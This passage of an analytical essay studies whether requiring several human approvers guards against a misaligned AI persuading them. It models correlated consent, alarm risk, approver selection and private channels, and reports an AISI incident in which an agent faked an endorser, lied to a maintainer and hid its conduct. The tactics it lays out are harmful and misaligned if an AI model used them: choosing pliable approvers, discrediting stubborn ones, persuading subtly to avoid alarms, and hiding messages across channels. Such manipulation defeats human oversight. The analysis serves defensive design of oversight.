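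The protection from an added approver also depends on how the others behave, since approvers may check less carefully when they know that colleagues will also look. Three independent approvers who each let through 45 percent of bad requests are no better as a group than two who each let through 30 percent.

### The risk of being caught

A refusal stops one request. An approver who realizes that the AI has tried to mislead her can also tell the other approvers, the security team or the company that built the system. Suppose that each approver has a 20 percent chance of raising the alarm in this way, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five does so is

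$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

This changes what happens when the AI keeps asking. Now suppose that each approver consents to a bad request 65 percent of the time, refuses quietly 15 percent of the time and raises the alarm 20 percent of the time, and that one alarm ends the matter. All three consent to any one request about 27 percent of the time, and at least one raises the alarm 49 percent of the time. Otherwise the AI asks again. An AI that continues until everyone consents or someone raises the alarm succeeds with probability

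$$\frac{0.275}{0.275 + 0.488} \approx 0.36$$

The table gives the same calculation for other cases, always with a 65 percent chance that each approver consents.

| Approvers | No alarms | 1% alarm rate | 5% alarm rate | 20% alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 98% | 93% | 76% |
| Three | 100% | 90% | 66% | 36% |
| Five | 100% | 70% | 34% | 15% |

If approvers never raise an alarm, an AI that keeps trying will eventually get approval, however many approvers there are. With an alarm rate of only 5 percent, going from one approver to five cuts the AI's chance of success from 93 to 34 percent. An added approver protects partly by refusing, but against a patient AI, the chance that she will report the attempt may matter more.

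The risk of exposure may also deter an AI from trying to manipulate approvers. If an attempt on one approver has a 65 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of exposure, the AI gains on average when success is worth more than about a third of what it would lose through exposure. With five approvers, success has to be worth nearly six times that loss. The calculation assumes that the AI has something to lose, and an AI that expects its developer to replace it next month may have very little.

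All of this depends on the approvers noticing something worth reporting, and they won't if the persuasion looks like ordinary good advice. An AI that has been right about prescriptions for a year might recommend, with accurate figures, that the hospital give it a little more authority. The pharmacist would have no reason to alert anyone, whether the AI was honest or working toward something else. The alarm rate would then be close to zero, and the left-hand column of the table would apply.

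Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, expect aggressive persuasion by an AI to attract suspicion more often but to have more influence when nobody notices it. They also think specious arguments may make an overseer more careful. If so, adding approvers gives an AI a reason to be subtle, since each one is another person who might spot an aggressive attempt, and the requests that remain would be the hardest to report.

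AI monitors may not close this gap. Levy and colleagues had language models judge messages for signs of manipulation. The judges generally found it on questions with a right answer, but only when they had access to the documents behind the claims. An approver who receives only a summary has much the same limitation.

The approvers' alarms may be linked, just as their consents may be. If one attempt in five is so clumsy that anyone would notice it, and the other four are too subtle for anyone to notice, each approver still has a 20 percent alarm rate. But five approvers would raise the alarm no more often than one, so the chance of an alarm would be 20 percent instead of 67. Adding approvers also increases false alarms. If each approver independently reports 5 percent of honest requests by mistake, a group of five will raise an alarm over about 23 percent of them, and the people who receive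 the reports may stop taking them seriously.

### An AI that invented an endorser

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get a real person's approval by deception during tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests of seven models on cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source software project, invented a second person to endorse it, and pressed one of the project's maintainers to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

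The conditions were unusually permissive. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. Nobody told them not to deceive outsiders. In some runs, a mistake led the agent to conclude that it could not complete the task within its scope, but agents also overstepped in some runs without that mistake. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and says it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

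Experts disagree about how significant this behavior is. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thinks people should take the behavior extremely seriously because it has appeared in models from several developers. Levy and colleagues report that AISI has since built a simulated test for it, and that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra shows a similar tendency to deceive.

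The outcome supports the view that human approvers still provide protection. The agent had an invented ally and was willing to lie, but one person's refusal stopped it. A member of the public also grew suspicious and opened the code in a secure, isolated environment. Both could judge the code itself without relying on its advocates' claims.

However, the agent also faked a second endorsement, and a project that required two endorsements without checking who gave them could have counted it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent tried to make its earlier conduct look harmless and considered returning under a new identity, so the risk of exposure did little to deter it. AISI learned of the attack when its own network monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases.

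The agent was a stranger asking for trust it had not earned, so the incident is weak evidence about how an approver would respond to a system that she deals with every day and that has served her well. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers about a related scenario, in which a misaligned AI persuades an engineer at an AI company to accept vulnerable code. One put the added risk of a bad decision below five percentage points, because automated monitors would catch the flaw anyway. Several put it above 30 points, and one of them expected engineers to trust coding assistants that are usually reliable. Eight people can't settle the matter, but they disagreed partly about whether familiarity would make an approver less wary.

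### Choosing the approvers

So far, this section has assumed that the AI must deal with whichever approvers the rule names. It might instead choose whom to approach, or influence who becomes an approver. In the AISI incident, the agent researched the project's maintainers before trying to win their approval, so this worry is more than theoretical.

Suppose five approvers differ in how easily the AI can win their consent to a bad request, with chances of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent. Under a two-of-five rule, the AI can avoid the three people most likely to object by approaching only the first two, who both consent 63 percent of the time. If each person it approaches has a 20 percent chance of raising the alarm, approaching two people instead of five also cuts its risk of exposure from 67 to 36 percent. Under a unanimity rule, the AI has to approach all five, and their chances of consenting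 multiply to about 0.9 percent. The comparison with salespeople fails here because a salesperson can move on to a more willing customer.

Influence over appointments is harder to deal with. If the AI could have the two most stubborn approvers replaced by people as easy to persuade as the first, its chance of winning unanimous approval would rise from 0.9 percent to about 26 percent. It wouldn't need to ask for this openly. An AI that drafts staff assessments could make a difficult approver look obstructive, and one that helps plan a reorganization could propose merging her job with someone else's. In the forum scenario described earlier, the politician's AI similarly turned him against a longtime adviser.

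The best protection is to require the same consents for changing the list of approvers as for granting the AI authority. To remove the most stubborn approver, the AI would then have to persuade her first. The list should name verified people, so that an invented endorser doesn't count. Signing keys tied to known individuals, like those in the experiment with Alice, Bob and Carol, already do this well. The drawback is that an approver who is corrupt, or who refuses everything, becomes hard to remove. An organization could let an outside body replace her, but the AI might then try to persuade that body, so it would need to get its information about her from a source other than the AI.

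Another answer is to draw the approvers by lot from a larger pool after a request arrives. If the AI could pick its own panel of three from the five people above, it would persuade all three about 32 percent of the time. Against a panel drawn at random, its average chance is 9.5 percent. That is still ten times its chance when all five must approve, because the most stubborn person is often left out. The same panel also has to handle any repeat of the request. If every refusal led to a new draw, the AI could keep asking until it got the three easiest people to persuade, who come up together in one draw out of ten.

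## How strongly AI persuades, and whether it moves different people together

How much protection several approvers give depends on how likely the AI is to persuade any one of them and how much they tend to give in together. The examples so far have assumed values for both. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, so there is some evidence about the first. The evidence about the second comes from studies with other purposes.

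### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the most demanding test. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting any data.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The partner was either a person or one of several AI models, and the researchers didn't say which. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the difference between the groups measures the effect of persuasion.

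The human persuaders had strong reasons to try. Some came from a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public. Others were canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations on the job, or debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research, and the best could win £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned after two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

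| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift caused, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion-level debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, the best, a coached debater, moved people by 9.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

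In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

The researchers attribute the AI's lead mainly to how much information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about three for the uncoached debaters, and its lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, since their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

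It is less clear how fast this ability is growing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier set of experiments with the same lead researcher, estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. The developer's later training made more difference, as two versions of GPT-4o of equal size were 3.5 points apart. The more persuasive version moved people by nearly 12 points in 2025, close to the 13 points in the newer experiments. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a ceiling, but the newer average includes some older models, and the two studies used different proposals. The earlier study estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would reach about 16 points.

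### People who check the AI's answers

An approver is supposed to question what the AI tells her. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who did this with GPT-4 while analyzing a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommending one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 generally defended it harder, although nobody had asked it to win an argument.

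When a consultant questioned its answer, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. If the consultant pressed on, it added apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, without changing its conclusion. After further questions, it mixed claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly "we" language. It sometimes admitted an error but described it as minor.

An approver who checks a request by questioning the AI may therefore get a stronger sales pitch. If three approvers do this separately, each gets her own pitch, and all three may feel that they have checked the request. Walsh recommends verifying facts outside the chat.

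The study is weaker evidence about how many people give in. Walsh does not say how many consultants accepted a wrong answer. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, says the study involved 244 consultants, but that count may include people who never challenged the AI. The study also used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and a current model might admit its mistakes more readily or defend them more skillfully.

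A quiz experiment comes closer to measuring the chance that an AI gets a bad request approved. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to ten two-choice questions, so participants had a reason to resist bad advice. Some took the quiz alone. The others had a chat partner, either a person who earned a bonus for persuading them or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. On a random half of the questions, the partner argued for the wrong answer.

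When the partner argued for the right answer, quiz takers followed Claude 89 percent of the time and human partners 85 percent. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, they followed Claude 46 percent of the time and humans 35 percent. Claude's lead over humans was nearly three times as large when arguing for the wrong answer, though quiz takers still chose the right answer more often than not. If three such people decided independently, all three would accept the wrong answer about 10 percent of the time with Claude arguing for it, and about 4 percent with a human partner.

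The 46 percent figure probably overstates the effect of persuasion, since some quiz takers would have chosen the wrong answer anyway. Liu and colleagues also found that Claude's influence declined over the ten questions, while the human partners' did not. They suggest that people stopped complying as they learned the AI was unreliable. An approver may not learn this in time, because a bad grant of authority can take months to go wrong.

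### From volunteers to officials

The people in these experiments had far less at stake than an approver does. Someone who shifted 13 points toward a housing policy after a chat wasn't responsible for adopting it, and participants in the donation experiment could give away at most £1. A chief pharmacist who signs away her department's checks may have to explain a death. She also knows that an AI is asking her for something, while participants in the British experiments didn't know whether their partner was an AI.

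Knowing more about an issue seems to help people resist AI persuasion, but only a little. The AI led the human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew less about an issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. However, these participants were members of the public, and a pharmacist knows far more about prescribing errors than they knew about the issues. People who volunteer for online surveys may also be more open to persuasion than people whose job includes refusing requests.

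Other differences suggest that the experiments understate the danger. The participants talked to a stranger, usually for about 15 minutes, whereas the hospital's AI may have been giving its three directors good advice for a year. No participant depended on the persuader for the records that would settle the question, or had staff who wrote their briefings with the same persuader. Developers have also released stronger models since the last of these conversations.

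No one has tested AI persuasion on officials who face a grave decision, so we have to rely on expert judgment. Levy and colleagues surveyed eight researchers, who estimated that a misaligned AI's persuasion would raise the chance of a bad decision by 20 to 30 percentage points on average, though the researchers disagreed widely.

### Whether tailoring helps

According to the collapse argument, an AI can persuade a group of different people by giving each a different argument. The best-known evidence for this comes from debates in which GPT-4 out-argued most of its human opponents. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and in half of the conditions the opponent had some personal facts about them, which Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* lists as gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment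 and political affiliation.

In the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with the personal facts was the more persuasive side 64.4 percent of the time. Gizmodo misreports this as GPT-4 being 64.4 percent more persuasive. The figure means odds of about 1.8 to 1 in GPT-4's favor, compared with even odds for equal debaters.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that GPT-4's odds of winning people over were 82 percent better than a human's when it had the personal facts and 21 percent better when it didn't. Chance could easily explain the 21 percent difference. Human debaters gained nothing measurable from the same facts. These estimates are imprecise because each condition had only 150 debates. GPT-4's true advantage over a human when it had the facts could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 161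 percent.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested tailoring on a much larger scale, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers tried three methods. They gave the model each participant's initial rating of the issue and their explanation of it. They trained models on conversations labeled with the participants' attitudes and nine facts about each person. They also built a second model that used all this information to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of about nine points, and no method added more than one point. Instructing the model to use many facts and pieces of evidence added 2.3 points.

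The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The debates compared a tailored AI with a human opponent, while the larger experiments compared an AI that had personal information with the same AI without it, and found that the information added little. An AI without that information can still learn about a person during a conversation. If a participant writes that she worries about her rent, the next message can address rent. This kind of adjustment may explain part of why conversations in the larger experiments persuaded people 41 to 52 percent more than a fixed 200-word message.

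Research on human persuaders also finds little benefit in matching persuasion to the person. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* combined eight experiments with canvassers and ordinary people, and found that persuaders did no better with listeners who shared their gender or other demographic characteristics. In the British experiments with debaters and canvassers, most human persuaders said they relied more on stories, open questions or their partner's values than on facts, but their conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

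On balance, the evidence suggests that the kind of personal data found in a marketing database makes an AI slightly more persuasive. No experiment here gave a model what it could learn about someone by working with them every day.

### One argument for everyone

Weak tailoring means that a general argument works about as well as a personal one, so the AI may not need a different argument for each director. It can write one good case and send it to all of them. An organization that has chosen approvers with different outlooks benefits less from their differences if the same case persuades them all. Weak tailoring could still make a rule that requires several consents more effective, because an AI that cannot find each approver's weak spot may fail with at least one of them.

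*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019) argues that people who start from very different opinions respond to the same information by moving in the same direction and by about the same amount. In one experiment, Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby had some participants read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat income tax. They ran the experiment with about 1,000 members of the public and again with policy professionals in Washington, including political staffers, journalists and lawyers. Among the professionals, Democrats and Republicans started about 2.5 points apart on a seven-point scale. Members of both parties moved toward the flat tax by between half a point and a full point, and so did members of the public.

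The result for the professionals matters most here, because their work is more like an approver's than a survey volunteer's is. They knew the subject and many probably had firm views on it, yet their views shifted about as much as everyone else's.

Coppock acknowledges that one group sometimes moves by three points and another by five, and that people may turn against a proposal when they learn that a group they dislike supports it. But he finds backlash against information itself very uncommon, and the finished book, *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), calls it "rare to nonexistent". An organization therefore can't count on a skeptical approver becoming more skeptical as the AI argues more.

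If the AI's case moves all approvers by the same amount, a unanimous decision depends on the one who starts out least supportive. Suppose the three hospital directors consent once their support for the AI's request reaches 75 on a scale of 100, and they start at 70, 65 and 50. If the case moves each of them by 13 points, they reach 83, 78 and 63, so the third director refuses and the request fails. If it moves each by 25 points, all three consent. Whenever the third director consents, the other two do as well, so the chance of winning all three equals the chance of winning her. Bardhi and Guo's model gave the same result for approvers who judge the same question.

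The only protection is therefore how far the third director starts from consenting, and that distance may shrink faster than the example suggests. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* estimates that its most persuasive AI would have moved the average participant by 16 points and those who initially disagreed by 26, partly because they had more room to move.

Coppock's finding is about averages, however, and people in groups with the same average response can still differ widely. In the quiz experiment, some people followed Claude's advice on one question in ten and others on all of them. Suppose the AI has a 95, 65 and 35 percent chance of persuading each of three approvers, who decide independently. It would persuade all three about 22 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent if its chance with each were 65 percent. This kind of variation strengthens the case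 for requiring several approvers.

An average shift of 13 points also doesn't show who shifted. The AI may make strong arguments for some requests and weak ones for others, with the strong ones persuading nearly everyone. Or every argument may persuade about the same share of people, with chance deciding which ones. Both would produce the same average and the same weak effect of tailoring. In the first case, three approvers give little more protection than one, while in the second their errors are independent.

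### The arithmetic of correlated consent

A correlation, ρ (rho), can measure how strongly approvers' decisions on a bad request are linked. At ρ = 0, one approver's consent makes no difference to the chance that another will consent. At ρ = 1, they always give the same answer.

Statisticians often use the beta-binomial model for situations in between. It assumes that each case the AI makes for a bad request has its own chance of persuading an approver, that this chance is the same for every approver, and that the approvers then decide independently. The more this chance varies from one case to the next, the more correlated the approvers' decisions are.

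Let p again be the average chance that one approver consents. The second approver's chance, once the first has consented, is

$$p + \rho(1-p)$$

With p = 0.65 and ρ = 0.3, this is 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.755. Her colleague's consent is a sign that the AI has made a strong case this time, so she is more likely than usual to consent. If the first two have both consented, the third approver's chance is

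$$\frac{p(1-\rho) + 2\rho}{1+\rho} = \frac{0.455 + 0.6}{1.3} \approx 0.81$$

The chance that all three consent is the product of the three:

$$0.65 \times 0.755 \times 0.81 \approx 0.40$$

The table extends the calculation to other rules and correlations, always with p = 0.65.

| Correlation | Two of three | All three | All five | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
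| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Even a modest correlation removes much of the protection that a large group of approvers gives. At a correlation of 0.3, six approvers give as much protection as three independent ones. Ten approvers let a bad request through 18 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for ten independent approvers. Correlation changes little under the two-of-three rule, which gives no protection against an AI this persuasive even when the approvers are independent.

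Correlation also matters when the AI is a poor persuader. If each approver gives in only 5 percent of the time, three independent approvers all consent to a bad request about once in 8,000 attempts. With a correlation of 0.3, they all consent about once in 120. The risk is still small, but it is about 65 times what an organization would calculate by multiplying the approvers' individual error rates.

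The correlation doesn't fully determine how much extra approvers help, because different causes can produce the same value. In the earlier illustration of a shared misleading record, the correlation is about 0.8 and the rate of bad approvals never falls below 60 percent, whereas in the beta-binomial model each extra approver lowers the rate, though by less and less. A shared record is therefore worse for a large group than the correlation alone would suggest.

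None of the experiments described here was designed to measure the correlation, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, pooled 59 randomized experiments on campaign advertisements and found small effects whatever the message and whoever received it. If an AI's cases for its requests differed as little in strength as those advertisements did, the differences would produce little correlation. But topics seem to matter in conversations with AI. In the British experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3 to 9.6 points across the ten policy proposals.

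The quiz experiment could supply a first estimate of the correlation. Its 354 quiz takers with Claude as a partner each answered ten of 54 questions, so about 66 of them answered each question, and Claude argued for the wrong answer with about half of these. Researchers could check whether the people who gave in were spread evenly over the questions or concentrated on a few. If Claude misled nearly everyone on some questions and almost no one on others, the correlation would be high. Researchers would also have to allow for questions that people get wrong without help, which they could identify from the answers of those who took the quiz alone.

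An estimate from a quiz would still leave out links specific to approvers, who may read the same briefing, know who has already signed, and talk to one another before they decide.

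## Rules for deliberation among the approvers

Approvers who discuss a request before deciding may notice things that each would have missed alone, but they may also talk one another into approving it. An organization can influence which happens by setting rules for what the approvers compare, when they vote, and whether they can change a refusal after discussion.

### What approvers gain by conferring

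An AI that writes to each approver separately can describe the same request in different ways. The hospital's AI might tell the chief pharmacist that her staff will spend the time they save on complex cases, and tell the finance director that the hospital will need fewer pharmacists. Each message looks fine by itself, but if the two talked for five minutes, they would notice the contradiction and have a reason to doubt whatever else the AI had told them.

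Conferring can also make it easier to refuse. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one student in each group were secretly working for Asch, and on most rounds they gave the same wrong answer. People who do this task alone make mistakes less than 1 percent of the time, but Asch's participants went along with the wrong majority about 37 percent of the time. When one other person in the group answered correctly, participants gave the wrong answer about a quarter as often. Participants also went along with the majority less often when the dissenter gave a different wrong answer.

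An approver who hears a colleague object may therefore voice doubts she would otherwise have kept to herself. Asch's results also show the danger of hearing two colleagues consent first. A decision about an AI's authority seldom has an obvious right answer, as his task did, so an approver may be even less willing to trust her own judgment over the group's.

### Private and public messages

Economists and computer scientists have worked out how much a persuader gains by writing to voters separately. Suppose the three hospital directors all judge whether a request is good, and two consents are enough to approve it. As in the earlier examples, 30 of every 100 requests are good, and each director consents when she is at least 75 percent sure. The AI can then get each director to accept the 30 good requests and ten bad ones.

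If the AI must send everyone the same message, the directors all accept the same ten bad requests, and 40 pass. With private messages, it can spread the bad requests among them:

| Requests | Pharmacist | Medical director | Finance director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 good | Consents | Consents | Consents |
| 5 bad | Consents | Consents | Refuses |
| 5 bad | Consents | Refuses | Consents |
| 5 bad | Refuses | Consents | Consents |

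Each director still accepts only ten bad requests, but 15 now pass, for a total of 45 requests. With the public message, all three directors accepted every bad request that passed, although two consents were enough. With private messages, the AI can seek the third consent for a different bad request instead. With five directors and a two-of-five rule, 55 requests would pass instead of 40. Under unanimity every consent is needed, so 40 pass whether the messages are public or private.

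These directors each consider only their own message, like the voters in *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019). Bardhi and Guo's approvers also consider when their own vote would change the outcome, and they can do far worse under a rule that requires only some of them to consent.

If the three directors compare their messages, the plan in the table fails. The AI recommends each successful bad request to only two of them, so the third director's message would reveal that the request is bad. If the AI expected them to compare messages, its best option would be to send all three the same one, and 40 requests would pass. In this example, conferring therefore prevents five bad approvals in every 100 requests.

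Public messages can also win a majority. Castiglioni and colleagues describe a politician whose position on an issue is equally likely to be any of three, each favored by a different voter. With the payoffs in their example, a voter supports him if she thinks there is at least a 37.5 percent chance that he holds her position. If he says nothing, each voter puts the chance at 33 percent and all three vote against him. If he reveals his position, he gets one vote. If he publicly rules out one of the positions he doesn't hold, the voters who favor the remaining two each put the chance at 50 percent, and he wins by two votes to one every time without lying.

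If he needs all three votes, no public message works, because each voter must see at least a 37.5 percent chance that he holds her position, and the three chances have to add up to 100 percent. But private messages can work on voters who don't think about one another's messages. He always asks for the vote of the person whose position he holds, and five times in six he also asks the other two. When he asks for a voter's vote, there is then a 37.5 percent chance that he holds her position, so she agrees, and he wins all three votes 83 percent of the time. If the voters told one another when he had asked all three, each voter's estimate would fall back to 33 percent, and they would all refuse.

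The approvers in Bardhi and Guo's model wouldn't need to confer, because each already reasons as if the others had consented. Most people don't reason that way, so conferring may protect them even when approval must be unanimous, provided that what is good for one approver can be bad for another.

### Channels that only some approvers share

Approvers often see only some of the same material. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) show in *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* that this overlap restricts a persuader only when one approver sees everything that another sees. Otherwise, the persuader can do as well as if he could message each approver privately.

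Suppose the AI posts to a dashboard, a weekly report and a shared mailbox. The pharmacist reads the dashboard and the report, the medical director reads the report and the mailbox, and the finance director reads the dashboard and the mailbox. Any two of them share a channel, but the AI can still send the pharmacist a private message. It puts a random number on the dashboard and a second number in the report, chosen so that the two add up to the message. The other two approvers each see only one number and can't learn anything about the message from it. With four channels, the AI could reach any one of six approvers alone in this way, if each read a different pair.

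Hospital directors don't decode numbers, so this shows what is possible in principle and not what an AI would be likely to do. A cruder version is easier to imagine, such as a sentence in the report that alarms only someone who has seen a particular chart on the dashboard.

The same theory suggests a simple safeguard, letting one approver see everything the AI sends to the others. Suppose the medical director does so in the two-of-three example. At least three quarters of the requests the finance director accepts are good. Any request approved without the finance director's consent needs the medical director's. She can identify these requests because she sees that the AI advised the finance director to refuse them, so at least three quarters of them are good too. The number of approvals therefore falls back to 40 without any discussion. This works only if she has time to read everything.

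### How discussion can wear down a refusal

Discussion helps only if people mention what their colleagues don't know. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus showed that groups tend to dwell on information that every member already has. In a recent test of this kind, reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. For each candidate, each member had four facts that everyone shared and two that nobody else had, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling the private facts. Groups without help mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate, and only 15 of these 46 groups chose that candidate unanimously.

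In an approval meeting, everyone would have the AI's briefing. If one approver, a pharmacist, had also checked a ward's error log herself, what she found there would be the information most likely to go unmentioned, although it could decide the matter.

Groups also tend to adopt the view that most of their members held at the start. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reconstructed the first ballots of more than 200 criminal juries and found that the side with the majority on the first ballot won about nine times in ten. The minority may have given in to pressure, or the evidence that persuaded most jurors at first may have persuaded the rest later. If approvers behave like this for any reason, unanimity loses much of its value.

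Suppose again that each of three approvers independently consents to a bad request 65 percent of the time. All three consent at first 27 percent of the time, and exactly two consent another 44 percent. If two consenting approvers win over the third nine times in ten, the chance of approval is

$$0.275 + 0.9 \times 0.444 \approx 0.67$$

The AI has to persuade only two of the three approvers, because those two persuade the third. The three are therefore slightly worse than one approver alone, even though the rule still requires all of them to consent.

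It is uncertain how easily persuasion spreads from one person to another. One proposal for protecting AI company staff from persuasive systems assumes that someone persuaded by an AI can't persuade a colleague in the same way. That may be true of a technique that relies on exact timing or on months of trust in the AI. It is less plausible for an argument, which the persuaded person can repeat. A pharmacist's endorsement may also carry more weight with the medical director than the AI's words.

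*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) gives some experimental support for this. An AI tried to persuade a participant while a second AI joined as another listener. Participants changed their attitudes more when the second AI gave in than when it held out. Their acceptance rose noticeably at the third turn, when the second AI announced that it was convinced, and the effect was larger if the participants and the AIs had chatted beforehand. The result fits Asch's findings that people conform to a majority and that a single dissenter helps them resist it. However, the second listener was a machine, and colleagues who have worked together for years might influence each other more.

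### Winning the key approver first

Caillaud and Tirole's *Consensus Building* (2007) explains why even careful people may rely on a colleague's approval. In their model, a sponsor wants a group to approve his project and controls the only detailed report about it. Reading the report takes a member time and effort, but she learns from it whether the project would be good for her. Her choice depends on how likely she thinks this is beforehand.

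Suppose that a member gains 100 from a good project, loses 100 from a bad one, and counts the effort of reading the report as a loss of 40. If she thinks the chance of a good project is below 40 percent, she refuses without reading, because her expected gain from reading is less than 40. Between 40 and 50 percent, she reads the report and signs if it is favorable. At 50 percent or above, she signs even if the sponsor gives her no report. Caillaud and Tirole call the first kind of member a "hard-core opponent", the second a "mellow opponent" and the third an "ally".

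Let the pharmacist start at 45 percent and the finance director at 35, with a 30 percent chance that the project is good for both. If the sponsor approaches the finance director first, she refuses. He therefore gives the report to the pharmacist, who finds the project good for her 45 percent of the time and signs. Her signature is news to the finance director, whose estimate rises to

$$\frac{0.30}{0.45} \approx 0.67$$

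That is well above 50 percent, so she signs without reading anything. The project passes 45 percent of the time, although both members were initially skeptical, and a third of the projects that pass are bad for the finance director.

If only the finance director's consent had been necessary, the project would never have passed. Adding a second veto made approval possible because it changed her behavior. The earlier result that an extra veto can't make a bad approval more likely assumed that the other approvers wouldn't change their behavior. The order in which the sponsor asks also matters here, unlike in Bardhi and Guo's model.

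Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade, and find that it doesn't depend on the sponsor controlling what the members say to one another. Letting the two directors talk would therefore not prevent it. A rule that nobody may sign without reading the report would prevent it, but it could also block good projects. Because the finance director would have to read the report too, the project could pass only in the 30 percent of cases in which it was good for both. The pharmacist's expected gain from reading would be 30, less than the cost of 40, so she would refuse without reading, and the project would never pass. If the hospital instead required both directors to read every report, the project would pass in those 30 percent of cases.

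In the model, reading the report always reveals the truth, so this remedy looks stronger than it is. If an AI had written a misleading report, the finance director might read it carefully and still make the same mistake as the pharmacist.

### Experiments with an AI in the group

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have had an AI try to persuade a group of people who then voted. The large persuasion studies, including *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, put each listener alone with the persuader. Several recent experiments have added AI systems to groups making decisions, but mostly to help with the discussion.

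In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had groups of three divide real donations, $7,200 in all, among nine charities. In each round, members wrote down how they would divide the money among three of the charities, chatted for five minutes and then wrote down a division again. In some rounds, a language model led the chat with instructions to help the group agree. It didn't significantly increase agreement, but it shifted the shares of certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, although nobody had asked it to favor any charity. Participants also reported more trust in the process under the conditions in which the AI shifted the shares.

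The 5.5-point shift was the largest of many possible shifts, and Parisi and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, so the figure may be partly due to chance. But participants' trust was evidently a poor guide to whether the facilitator was influencing them. Approvers shouldn't treat their feeling that an AI ran a fair meeting as evidence that it did.

The hiring experiment did end in a vote. In two thirds of its 138 groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in when it judged that it could help, by summarizing the discussion, prompting a quiet member or arguing for an alternative. It wasn't told which candidate was best. Of the 46 groups in each condition, 26 chose the best candidate unanimously when GPT-5 wrote to members privately, 26 when it wrote to everyone, and 15 without it.

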